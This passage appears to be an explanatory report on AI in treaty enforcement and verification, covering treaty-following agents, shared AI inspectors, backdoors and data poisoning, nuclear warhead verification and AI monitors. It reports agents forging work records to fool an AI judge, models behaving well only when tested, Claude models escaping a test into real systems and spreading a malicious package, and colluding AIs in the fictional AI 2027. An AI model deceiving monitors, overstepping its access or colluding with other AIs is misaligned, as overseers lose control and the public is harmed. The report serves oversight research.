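|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $0.2 million | 0.2% |
| 1 day | $4.8 million | 4.6% |
| 30 days | $144 million | 59% |

Even if only 4.7% of a detector's alarms about AI violations were correct, as with the imaginary detector for biological weapons, a government could still justify a pause of about a day at these prices. Inspectors could use the day to check whether the breach was real before deciding on anything more serious.

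The formula assumes that the stop prevents the whole loss and that money is a fair measure of that loss. It works poorly where stopping is itself dangerous, as with software that runs a hospital or a power grid.

### Three ways to divide the work

A government that wants fast enforcement can put a fixed rule, a person or an AI system in charge of the decision to stop.

| Design | Cost of a false stop | Cost of a missed breach | How an adversary could exploit it |
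|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tripwire, with later human review | Usually small, if the stop is short and easy to reverse | High for any breach that the designers didn't foresee | Stay just below the threshold, or trigger a rival's tripwire on purpose |
| AI proposes and a person approves | Lower, because the person can reject a bad proposal | The harm that occurs while the person decides, plus anything the AI doesn't report | Attack at night, or flood the person with alarms |
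| AI decides | Potentially very high, if the AI repeats a mistake at many sites | Low if the AI is good, but very high if somebody has compromised it | Deceive the AI or plant a backdoor |

A tripwire requires no trust in AI, but everyone bound by a treaty will probably know its threshold. A violator can keep each training run just below the threshold, much as investors in China tried to sell just before the trading halt. A state could also trigger false stops at a rival's data centres to slow it down. Designers can make false stops less rewarding by requiring two independent sensors to agree, and by restarting the data centre after a day unless inspectors find a reason to keep it shut.

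The second design depends mainly on whether a person can answer in time. On 11 July the agents extracted their first confidential data from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC, early on a Saturday. Twenty-six minutes later they had shared working passwords with one another. Someone on duty could have approved a stop in that time, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Security Magazine describes another AI-run attack that took less than an hour, which would leave little time to discuss whether to approve a stop.

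Designers also have to choose what the system does if nobody answers a request for approval. If it carries on, an attacker will try to keep the reviewers busy or strike while they are asleep. If it stops, an attacker can shut down a rival by raising more alarms than its staff can review. Even with enough staff, approval may become a formality.

When an AI system decides alone, its mistakes take effect before anybody can object. Hugging Face's investigators had a mild form of this problem when they first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models. The models' safeguards could not distinguish them from attackers, and blocked their requests because they contained real attack commands. The investigators switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and ran it on their own computers. If an AI system wrongly cut a company off from its own chips, the company might have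 no such alternative.

The July agents also tried to deceive an AI judge that they wrongly believed would check the records of their work for cheating. They researched how to alter those records, and METR found that about 7% of the records it evaluated contained successful forgeries, all of them small. The agents had never seen the judge, and an agent that could practise against a copy of its judge would probably do better.

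AI has to make the decision only if the harm happens too fast for a person to respond, no fixed rule can detect it, and pausing briefly as a precaution would do too much damage. Defending a hospital's network against a rapidly changing attack may meet all three conditions, since even briefly disconnecting the network could harm patients.

Much of AI development meets only the first two. Suppose an automated laboratory runs thousands of experiments a day, and a treaty forbids a few of them because of their purpose. Inspectors could not read all the plans in time, and a program that counts operations would miss the forbidden ones. Another option is to build the laboratory's agents to refuse to breach the treaty. But a government could also limit the laboratory to the number of experiments inspectors can review, and accept slower research. It would then depend less on AI judgement, provided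 its rivals accepted the same limit.

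## Could AI agents be built to obey treaties?

Nobody can yet build an AI agent that a rival state would have good reason to trust to obey a treaty, though researchers have worked out in some detail what such an agent would do. A treaty normally binds a government, which then has to control the people who work for it. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that the government's AI agents themselves refuse orders that breach the treaty.

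The idea comes from domestic law. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) worry that as agents improve, they will be able to commit more of the crimes that people commit with computers. They want agents that are loyal to their users but won't break the law for them. An earlier forum post, *Law-Following AI 1*, describes an AI motivated to obey the rules whether or not its user wants it to.

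O'Keefe and colleagues would give agents legal duties without the full rights of a legal person. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines the legal basis for this and whether anyone could build such agents. The treaty version avoids most of the legal difficulty, because states remain the only parties and the agent uses the treaty's text as a rulebook. Developers already train models to follow written principles in a similar way, but the technical difficulty remains.

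### Loyal but lawless

A government might want an AI agent that can disobey it, because other governments will fear an agent that always obeys. *Treaty-Following AI* uses the term "henchmen" for agents that serve their state's interests without regard for the law. Suppose a government tells such an agent to get a good result in a trade dispute, and the agent hacks the other side's negotiators. The victims can't tell whether an official ordered the attack or the agent thought of it, and they will probably assume an official ordered it. Even a government that meant to keep its treaties would have trouble proving it.

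Governments run the same risk with human staff, but people have more reasons to refuse. An official may object on moral grounds or fear foreign sanctions and prosecution under the next government, and may also leak the order to a newspaper.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this difference with dice. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned one US cent for each point they reported. Honest reports earned about 35 cents on average, and the maximum was 60. About 95% of the people who reported their own rolls were honest. Others had a machine report for them and set its goal on a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". About 15% of them chose full accuracy. When people instead had to write an explicit rule for each roll, about 75% stayed honest. People seem to find it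 easier to ask for cheating when they don't have to spell it out, and a minister could do so by telling an agent to "get us the best model you can by spring".

In a later study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and AI agents. They were not significantly more likely to ask the AI agents to cheat than the human ones. When the instructions called for full cheating, the AI models overwhelmingly obeyed, while about half of the human agents refused, even though they stood to earn more by complying.

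The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and the stakes were a few cents. Köbis and colleagues also tried several warnings against cheating. Strongly worded bans on cheating in that specific task worked best, but they usually did not eliminate it. States would train a treaty-following agent to observe a ban instead of just adding the ban to its instructions, so the experiment is better evidence of the problem than of how well such training would work.

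### An order in two halves

The simplest version of the proposal uses a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Before the agent accepts a goal or takes an action, it goes through a loop:

1. It looks for anything in the goal or plan that might raise a treaty issue.
2. It finds the provision that the plan might breach and works out the plausible readings.
3. If the text doesn't settle the matter, it consults other international law or the rulings of the treaty's own tribunal, and ranks the readings.
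4. It estimates how likely the plan is to be a breach and compares this with the legal risk that the treaty tolerates.
5. It refuses and perhaps suggests another plan, or it proceeds.

Suppose a treaty forbids any "training run" of more than 10²⁵ operations. A science ministry tells its agent to train a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and then pass the weights to the defence ministry, which will train the same model for another 9 × 10²⁴. Each job is 10% below the limit, but together they use 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, 80% above it.

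The agent notices the handover and looks up the limit. "Training run" could mean one job by one operator, or all the training that goes into one model. Under the customary rules for reading treaties, set out in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an interpreter should read the words in good faith, in context, and in light of the treaty's purpose. If one reading would leave the treaty without effect, the interpreter should prefer the other. If the one-job reading were correct, any government could escape the limit by dividing up the work, so the agent ranks the whole-model reading first. It might also check how the parties have applied the limit before.

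If the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that the limit applies to the whole model, and the treaty allows no more than a 5% risk of breach, the agent refuses. It could instead offer to train a model that stays within the limit across both ministries.

But if the science ministry doesn't tell its agent about the second half, the agent sees an ordinary job just under the limit. If it thinks there is a 5% chance that somebody will continue the training, it puts the risk of a breach at 0.8 × 0.05 = 4%, and proceeds. The defence ministry's agent might realise that it has received a partly trained model, unless somebody tells it the model is an old, permitted one. Both agents could apply the law correctly to what they knew while their government broke the treaty.

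The defence ministry might also use an agent without any treaty training. *Treaty-Following AI* identifies this loophole and presents three options for which agents a treaty should cover: a state's agents only in certain areas, all its agents, or every agent on its territory. The article mostly analyses the narrowest option. Wider coverage would close the loophole, but other governments would have many more agents to check.

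A 5% tolerance that seems cautious for one decision could allow many breaches over a year, because each agent would make tens or hundreds of thousands of decisions in that time, according to the article. If 1,000 of those each carried a 4% risk of a breach, about 40 would be breaches. A loyal agent would also have a reason to search for plans whose risk falls just below the tolerance.

Ranking the readings also causes problems. Government lawyers often argue for a defensible reading that suits their employer, even if a neutral judge would prefer another. States may want their agents to do the same, and the article suggests that the parties could overlook minor differences. But the difference in the example isn't minor. An agent that accepted any defensible reading might decide that each ministry had carried out a separate run.

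An AI agent might conclude that a treaty binds states but not the software they use. Negotiators could prevent this by naming AI agents in the text and making each state responsible for what its agents do.

### What states would gain

If AI agents refuse work that a treaty forbids, inspectors need to see less of what a state does, and the state exposes fewer secrets. The agents would also comply without a court or sanction having to act first. They could help secure promises as well as restrictions. For example, a state that leads in AI might agree to share the economic gains, and weaker states would want some assurance that it will still do so once they can no longer put pressure on it.

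Agents can also read much longer treaties than people would want to. Negotiators could write separate rules for individual data centres or military bases, and conditional rules for technology that doesn't exist yet. But a longer text would give agents more contradictions to resolve or exploit.

Agents built to obey a treaty would reduce the need for inspections less than it first appears, because the state owns the computers that run its agents and could retrain an agent or replace it with one that has never seen the treaty. The agents carry out the state's commitment automatically only as long as the state leaves them alone, and proving to a rival that the agreed agents are still running is an unsolved problem.

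### Can a model read a treaty?

A treaty-following agent has to be good at legal reasoning before its honesty matters. *GenAI as an International Lawyer* (Charlotin and Ridi, 2025) reports a test of Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o in the Jessup competition, where law students argue an invented case before an international court. The models wrote ten complete written arguments with very little human help, and the organisers mixed these with the students' entries. The judges, who didn't know which were which, gave the AI entries average to superior scores, with a few close to full marks. They liked the organisation and clarity of the AI entries but found the legal analysis weaker.

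Teams in the Jessup moot court competition write for both sides of the case, so a good score shows that a model can argue persuasively for either side. A treaty-following agent has to find the reading of the treaty that a fair judge would choose, even when its own ministry would prefer another. Skill in advocacy would be at least as useful to an agent that puts its ministry's wishes above the treaty.

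Deeks and Hollis (2025), in *Large Language Models and International Law*, found that a language model could describe a legal method correctly but fail to apply it. They asked ChatGPT and Meta AI about customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they regard them as binding. ChatGPT correctly explained that the standard method is to look for consistent behaviour by states and for signs that they consider that behaviour a legal duty. It then said that ten countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America supported the rule that states are responsible for armed groups they control. When asked for sources, it cited the same document for all ten, a South African university's guidelines on equality for gay and transgender people in Africa, which contained no evidence of what those governments thought about the rule.

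Meta AI did no better, and invented a ruling by the International Court of Justice. Deeks and Hollis still found the models useful as a starting point, because the models produced more than 40 pages of material in under 40 minutes. They recommend checking that material as a professor would check a student's research.

They also quote ChatGPT's statement, in another conversation, that it predicts likely words and doesn't evaluate the evidence. This is weak evidence of how the model works, because the model was only generating text about itself. The useless source is stronger evidence. However, ChatGPT's knowledge ended in July 2024, and customary law is a hard test because the evidence is scattered across the records of about 200 states. A treaty gives the agent one agreed text, and newer models can search for documents and keep a long treaty in context as they work.

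Newer models may also reason better. *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, by Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, reports a blind test in which law professors preferred AI answers to their peers' answers for contract-law students. But a new AI treaty would have almost none of the cases and textbooks that contract law has in abundance.

A government could also tamper with the material agents consult. Deeks and Hollis warn that if models begin to influence what people think the law is, states will have a reason to fill the internet with their own views of it. In 2025, a network of pro-Russian websites called Pravda was publishing up to 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence language models. *Treaty-Following AI* cites tests in which leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least a third of the time. A government that wanted to divide its training runs could publish hundreds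 of commentaries claiming that "training run" had always meant a single job. The parties could guard against this by having their agents consult only an authenticated record of the treaty and of how states have applied it.

### When the guard is the suspect

Better legal skill wouldn't solve the other problems that *Treaty-Following AI* lists. The agent's written reasoning is supposed to let people check its decisions, but what a model writes often doesn't match how it reached its answer. When trainers penalised models for writing openly about misbehaviour, the models learned to leave it out of their reasoning. Training on human approval can also teach a model to say what its user wants to hear, so an agent might adopt its ministry's preferred reading of a treaty or assume facts that suit the ministry.

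A model has less incentive to reason honestly about law than about mathematics, because a false step usually spoils a mathematical answer but may make it easier to reach the legal answer somebody wants. A very able legal reasoner might justify a treaty breach so well that no human lawyer could find the flaw.

The article suggests that states might not need to know how an agent reasons. They could test it on many cases until every state accepted its answers, much as people assess human judges by their consistency. Testing could catch honest mistakes, but it would be less effective against an agent that recognised a test and behaved well until it was over, as some models have done in experiments.

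An agent may also be biased towards its builder, or follow hidden instructions. Publishing its instructions would help if other states could confirm that the agent was using them.

Governance depends most heavily on alignment here, because the agent is its own safeguard. Suppose that an agent attempts to breach a treaty in 1% of sensitive tasks, and that a separate monitor misses one attempt in ten. If the two fail independently, a breach succeeds in 0.1% of sensitive tasks. If the only safeguard is the agent's own willingness to refuse, that safeguard has already failed whenever the agent attempts a breach, so breaches succeed in the full 1%.

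*Treaty-Following AI* says the framework would protect treaties from misaligned agents. It could do so if an agent misunderstands its ministry's wishes but still respects the treaty, but not if the agent only pretends to respect it. Training an agent to respect treaties may be easier than aligning it in every way. The paper acknowledges that its proposal depends on further research into lasting control of model behaviour, and that today's agents are probably too unreliable to use directly.

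*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) says that before governments give AI agents government power, they should verify that the agents will obey the law even when told to break it. A governance-first plan that relied on treaty-following agents would therefore need much of the alignment work finished before its treaty could take effect.

States could restore some separation by assigning other AI agents to police the original ones, as the article suggests for agents run by private companies. The policing agents would then have to be trustworthy too. A state can also cut off an agent's computing power at any moment, but somebody has to notice first that something is wrong.

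Still, if governments will use agents anyway, one that refuses most unlawful orders is better than one that refuses none. Treaty training could be a useful extra safeguard, particularly where people have another way to find a breach. Inspectors who counted operations at both ministries' data centres and traced the weights from one to the other could discover the divided training run without trusting either agent. A ban on using AI agents to automate AI research inside a government's own networks would be much harder to check from outside. If the agents' treaty training failed there, other governments might not find out until they saw what the research had produced.

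## Could rival states trust the same AI system?

Two rival states could probably share an AI inspector that answered a few narrow yes-or-no questions, if both could examine the machine first. Sharing one that judged a whole research programme would be much harder, because neither state can yet rule out that the other has planted hidden behaviour in the model.

Rival states might want a shared inspector because a treaty that goes beyond counting chips needs judgements that both sides accept. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two countries agree on warning signs in advance and slow development when the signs appear. Her examples include AI doing much more AI research on its own, and models making more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests. Wagman, who once chaired Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks such a pact can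 work without trust if cheating is easy enough to detect and the consequences are serious enough to deter it. But both governments would still have to believe whoever decided that a sign had appeared.

### An inspector that serves one side

Suppose State A builds an AI inspector that is perfectly aligned with its own officials, and offers it to State B. The officials sincerely want both sides to obey the treaty. They also want to learn how B trains its models, and to resolve doubtful cases internally before B hears about them.

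Suppose state A offers its rival, state B, an AI inspector to check both states' data centres for treaty violations. In B's data centres, the inspector reports violations to both governments, but it also reports B's training methods to A. In A's data centres, it takes doubtful cases to A's officials first. B should refuse the offer because the inspector is perfectly aligned with A.

B could test the inspector's verdicts for bias by preparing 1,000 doubtful cases and presenting each one twice, once as A's and once as B's. If the inspector flagged 300 cases under A's name and 450 under B's, the name would have to explain the difference, since the evidence was the same. The test is imperfect because the inspector might recognise the country from the language of the logs or the type of chip. The test also can't show whether the inspector passes on secrets.

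### When one side is far ahead

In his 80,000 Hours interview, Carl Shulman says the problem is easier when AI is a mature technology and any state can train a good system from textbook knowledge. Rival states then don't need to share a system, because each can get advice from its own AI and they can compare the answers. Secrecy remains a problem, since both systems need access to the evidence.

Trust is harder to establish when one state has a wide lead. A state that is behind, negotiating for safety standards and a share of the economic gains, can't assess the leader's AI very well. The leader may refuse to hand over the model's weights because they provide much of its bargaining power. Shulman compares this to a government buying foreign software such as Windows. The government's security agencies can search for backdoors and stop buying if they find one, but they can't be sure of finding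 them all.

He thinks the weaker state could still learn something from a stronger model it doesn't trust, because checking an argument is often easier than finding it. The weaker state's own AI could cross-examine the stronger one, make it state its hypotheses before an experiment, and require video of the experiment. With good enough rules, this process would separate true claims from false ones.

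Researchers have only begun to develop such rules. Shulman mentions an experiment in which Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had GPT-4 write programs with hidden backdoors and tested ways of keeping the backdoors out. The researchers made some progress but didn't catch everything. Cross-examination also suits some claims better than others. A model can prove a theorem step by step, but it can't prove in the same way that nobody at a laboratory is doing forbidden research.

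### Measuring a warhead without seeing it

Nuclear arms control has a similar problem, which researchers have studied for much longer. According to Princeton University, inspectors have counted submarines and missile silos but have not verified that states dismantled the warheads. To do that, they would need to confirm that an object in a container is a real warhead without learning anything about its design. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Barak, Glaser and Goldston, 2014) calls this a paradox.

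One solution is an information barrier, a device that takes a secret measurement, compares it with an agreed standard and displays only a pass or a fail. The host has to be sure that the device reveals nothing else, and the inspector has to be sure that the host hasn't rigged it to pass everything.

Britain and Norway have worked on such a device since 2007. Although they are allies, they had a real secret to protect, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help a country without nuclear weapons acquire them. Their device measures gamma rays from plutonium to check whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above a threshold, as it is in weapons-grade material. It doesn't reveal the exact mixture, which the host may want to keep secret.

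The two countries tested their procedures by role-play, with Norway as a nuclear state called Torland and Britain as the inspectors from Luvania. In June 2009 they tried out two prototypes of the device at a mock dismantlement site in Norway (UK-Norway Initiative, 2010).

Norway and the United Kingdom swapped roles in December 2010, when Norwegian inspectors visited a site at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. According to their 2015 paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*, for security reasons the hosts withheld the building plans and wouldn't discuss how they had built the warhead container. The inspectors therefore couldn't work out whether somebody could smuggle material out of the building or whether their seals and detector would work on the container. They also wondered whether the hosts could fake the detector's reading. Fire and explosives rules reduced the time they had,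 and they left with an incomplete picture of the site.

The device itself made more progress. The team tested it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, improved the analysis, and tested it again in 2014 on samples of known composition. By 2015 it could confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory. Norway and the United Kingdom still called it a research tool and said using it in a real inspection would be challenging.

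Part of the difficulty is showing both sides that the device does only what it should. The team wrote the software twice, once in an ordinary programming language and once in code close to what the machine runs, to see which would be easier to check. Both versions carry out one fixed calculation. An AI inspector is much harder to check, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody can read as a program.

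Even friendly states can lose confidence in a verification process. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* describes an American-British exercise in 2010 and 2011 in which the participants' confidence in the process was easy to disrupt. Norway and Britain concluded that trust in a partner is different from confidence that one would detect its cheating; a state can have either without the other. They wanted verification to produce high confidence however little the parties trusted each other.

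The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, a larger group of countries, concludes in its *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* that information barriers and inspection procedures should allow several countries to monitor the dismantling of warheads, though tough challenges remain.

### Five rounds with a neutron source

Barak, Glaser and Goldston worried that somebody could tamper with an information barrier's electronics or read the secret measurement stored inside. Their alternative avoids recording the secret by borrowing from zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for convincing somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

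The inspector starts with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine, and wants to know whether a second object is the same. The check works as follows:

1. The host secretly prepares two sets of detectors, which count neutrons by forming bubbles. Each set already contains a "negative" of the pattern that a real warhead would produce.
2. The inspector decides at random which set to use on which object.
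3. A source fires neutrons through both objects, and the detectors add the new bubbles to those already there.
4. If both objects are genuine, every point on both sets shows the same total.

Suppose the agreed total is 5,000 bubbles at each point. If a real warhead would add 3,000 at one point and 1,200 at another, the host preloads 2,000 and 3,800. The inspector sees 5,000 at both points and learns nothing about the warhead's shape.

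A host with a fake could prepare one set of detectors to match it, but this would work only if the inspector happened to use that set on the fake. The host has a 50% chance of going undetected in one round and about a 3% chance over five rounds (0.5⁵). Glaser (2015) gives the inspector's confidence as 50% after the first round and 95% after the fifth.

Researchers at Princeton demonstrated the physical technique in 2016, using metal cubes instead of a warhead. They still had to work out, among other things, how to confirm the warhead's identity, how to prepare and guard the detectors to both sides' satisfaction, and whether anybody could safely fire neutrons at a real weapon in a sensitive building (Princeton University, 2016).

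The method works because the inspector only has to check whether two objects are the same. Inspectors could ask some similarly exact questions about AI, such as whether a training run stayed below a set number of operations, but they have no reference object to compare against when judging whether research is harmless.

### A model that reads both sides' secrets

For less exact questions, *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using an AI model as the trusted third party. The two sides agree on the model, its instructions, and its permitted inputs and outputs. The model reads the confidential material, gives its answer and keeps no memory of what it read.

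In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores customers' data unsafely, but the company doesn't want to expose its code. An AI model reads the code and database, and can answer only "YES" or "NO". States could use the same setup to check whether a laboratory's code uses a training method banned by treaty.

Limiting the answer to one word doesn't protect a secret if the inspector can keep asking. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities (2²⁰). An inspector could ask whether a state owns more than 500,000 chips, then, if not, whether it owns more than 250,000, and so on, and soon work out the exact number. The parties would therefore have to agree on the number of questions as well as their wording. A model with a backdoor could also leak information through a prearranged pattern of false alarms.

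The model also has to give the right answer. Shumailov and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash 1,000 networks of 5 to 25 points, with each point in one of three colours, and asked it to check that no two connected points had the same colour. It was right only 35% of the time. Of the colourings it approved, 83% were valid, but it approved only 14% of all the valid colourings.

The model is old, and newer ones would probably do much better. The researchers also noticed that the models they tried wrote a correct program for checking the colours more often than they checked the colours correctly themselves. A model could therefore write the inspection program, and two states could read it together and run it instead of having the model do the inspection. They would then need to trust the model less, although this would work only for questions that a program can answer.

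### Which model is running?

Both states also need to know that the computer is running the model they agreed on. Secure hardware can provide evidence of this through remote attestation. The inspector sends a fresh random number. A protected part of the chip calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the software, and uses a secret key to sign the hash and the random number together. The inspector checks the signature and compares the hash with the agreed one. The random number prevents the host from replaying an old answer.

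In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), Duddu and He describe a prototype they built to run a language model in this way. They found that secure hardware wasn't enough, because a model could still reveal secrets in its answers, so they trained it to resist questions designed to extract them and added a monitor that rewrites answers containing sensitive information. On three test applications, the prototype was nearly as accurate as the original model and leaked very little. Its performance on other tasks fell by less than six percentage points.

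Duddu and He set a lower standard of secrecy than the one for warheads. They count a secret as protected if it doesn't appear in the output, even in paraphrase, but a rival might still infer it from a series of individually harmless answers.

Everyone using the prototype also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, since whoever holds the signing keys could forge an attestation. In a treaty between the US and China, that manufacturer might well be American. The design also doesn't address side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from a chip's timing or power use.

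Cryptography can hide the data from the computer, so states would not need to trust the manufacturer with secrets. According to Duddu and He, existing methods take hundreds of seconds per token. At 200 seconds per token, 500 tokens of reasoning would take more than a day. A treaty body that inspects a site twice a year could perhaps wait that long for a short answer, but a review of millions of lines of logs would take too long.

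Shumailov and colleagues point out that full attestation requires the parties to see the model and all the code that runs it, so in practice they have to use an open model. Any violator would then have a copy of the model on which to practise evading detection.

If the two sides used an open model, the leading state would at least not have to give away its best one. They could agree on an older model that anyone can download, and accept that it would be less capable. Attestation would prove that both were using the same file, but not that the file was free of backdoors. Shumailov and colleagues assume that somebody has already vetted the model for backdoors.

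### Training the inspector together

Two states that don't trust any existing model could train one together. They would agree on the data and code, supervise the training in a shared building, and re-run samples of it afterwards to check that nobody had changed anything. Shulman's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that each side could inspect the data and repeat the whole training run to see whether it produced the same model. Shulman thought this too optimistic, because people have managed to hide vulnerabilities even in open-source software, which anyone can read. If the agreed data already contain a hidden backdoor, repeating the training faithfully will reproduce it.

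Planting a backdoor can take very little data. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant one in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The largest model took no more poisoned documents than the smallest, although it was trained on over 20 times as much text. The backdoor's only effect was to make the models write gibberish when the trigger appeared. Teaching a much larger model to overlook one country's violations might take more poisoned documents.

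Suppose the shared AI inspector is trained on a billion documents, and somebody has poisoned 250 of them. People checking documents at random would have to read about 12 million for a 95% chance of seeing a poisoned one. At a minute each, that is a year's work for about 100 people. Two governments could afford to hire them, but the readers would also have to recognise the poisoned document, which might look like any other strange page from the internet.

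Researchers have had some success finding hidden behaviour when they have full access to a model. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only use it through its normal interface, did not. A state whose rival refuses to hand over the weights is in much the same position as the fourth team.

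In February 2026 Microsoft described a scanner for detecting backdoors in open-weight models, which it had tried on models with up to 14 billion weights. The scanner needs the model's files and works best on backdoors that always produce the same output. It might have more trouble finding a backdoor that made an inspector misjudge one kind of evidence.

Older results suggest that a complete solution is unlikely to come soon. In 2022 cryptographers proved, under standard assumptions, that someone training certain simple kinds of model can plant a backdoor that no practical test will find. In 2024 Anthropic reported that backdoors it had planted in its own models survived standard safety training.

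The two states could avoid some of this by each using its own AI model as an inspector. Both models would read the same evidence in a sealed room, and either could trigger a visit by human inspectors. A backdoor that made the host's model approve everything would not stop the rival's model from raising an alarm. Neither state would have to trust the other's AI to recognise violations. The rival could use false alarms to harass the host, so the treaty might limit how many visits each side can trigger a year. The host would still need to stop the rival's model from leaking what it read.

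### A treaty enforcer in fiction

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario written as a serious attempt at forecasting, describes a jointly built AI system that goes disastrously wrong. In one of its two endings, the United States and China each have a superintelligent AI that secretly pursues its own goals. In 2029, after an arms race, the two AIs propose a peace deal in which both countries will replace them with a shared successor, Consensus-1, supposedly designed to help both nations flourish.

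In the "race" ending of the fictional scenario AI 2027, American and Chinese AIs jointly design a new system, Consensus-1, and its hardware, and international monitors watch the United States replace its chips. But Consensus-1 is a compromise between the goals of the two AIs and serves neither country. In 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

The monitors in the story can see which chips the countries install, but not the new system's goals. Having a separate AI adviser for each country doesn't help either, because the Chinese AI detects what the American one is doing and makes a deal with it instead of warning anybody. Comparing the answers of two national systems works only if the systems aren't cooperating against both governments.

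*AI 2027* also describes how an honest version might work. Two states would design an AI that always obeyed their treaty, then gradually replace their existing systems with it. If one of them broke the deal when the replacement was 30% complete, the new AI running that 30% of its infrastructure would work against it. The new systems would also help find any data centres that either side had hidden. *AI 2027* argues that designing such an AI is impossible today but will be easy once somebody has solved alignment for superintelligent systems.

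In the scenario's other ending, the American superintelligence is aligned with a committee of company leaders and government officials, and the Chinese one is still misaligned. According to AI 2027's summary, the United States gets the Chinese AI to cooperate by promising it resources in deep space.

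## How reliable are current models as monitors of other AI systems?

Current models catch a good deal of misconduct by other AI systems, but they would also give a regulator some false all-clears. A monitor model is an AI system that watches, grades or reports on other AI systems. A regulator could use one to block an agent's dangerous actions as they happen, to search a developer's records afterwards, or to grade a model's answers in a safety test. Developers already use monitors in all three ways, so there is some evidence about how each use goes wrong.

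### Three break-ins and four monitors

Some of the most useful evidence comes from tests in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. According to Anthropic's assessment of the incidents, each model had to find a secret piece of text on a practice target. Each was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used a password or key leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

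Anthropic then ran several monitors on the records of three of the incidents to see which would have caught them.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow classifiers that look for cyberattacks | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% of turns |
| Automatic check on risky actions in Claude Code, a programming tool | Would have blocked 66% of actions | Would have blocked 55% | Would have blocked 7% |
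| General monitor that reads records afterwards | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% | Flagged the incident, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm it had done |
| New monitors that look for escapes from test environments | Caught it reliably | Caught it reliably | Caught it reliably |

The narrow classifiers would have stopped all three attacks, because one flag is enough to end a session. The general monitor, a Claude model with written instructions, missed the worst attack. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true and classified the attack as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, leaving only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

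Hiding the reasoning from the monitor would not always help. The research model's actions did not make it obvious that anyone had been harmed, and the monitor reacted to what the model wrote about those actions. A regulator could run the monitor with and without the reasoning and have a person review any record where the two results differ greatly.

A person might also be misled by what a model says. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated. It now says it should not have based that judgment on the models' own statements. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 record to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

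The successes in the table are also somewhat less impressive than they look. Anthropic built the new monitors after learning of incidents like these. It doesn't use the narrow classifiers in cybersecurity tests, because they flag so much of the work the tests require. Even a good warning achieves little if nobody acts on it, as when OpenAI staff dismissed one two weeks before the Hugging Face breach.

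A regulator would need AI most for searching old records. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed some. A person spending one minute on each of those would need more than 80 years of full-time work. The search found the four known incidents and no others as serious. An earlier AI-run search for transcripts with internet access had missed a whole set of them, including the one with the fourth incident.

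### Would a monitor favour its relatives?

In that search, a Claude model judged which other Claude models had misbehaved. Models tend to give better ratings to models that resemble them, so a regulator that audited several developers with one company's model would face a similar problem.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models mark the answers that 39 models gave to difficult exam questions. The judges had no answer key. The researchers measured how alike two models were by how far their answers to a multiple-choice version matched, beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. The basic formula is

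similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If two models are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they should both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their expected agreement is 82%. If they are actually both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues used a refined version of this measure that also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

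Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them more, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, because accurate models tend to resemble each other. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, one Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%.

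The effect also appears in newer models. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models handle risks to children, used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as judges and analysed 7,489 of their decisions. After adjusting for the strictness of each judge and the quality of each model's answers, it found that judges were somewhat less likely to call an answer unacceptable if it came from their own model family.

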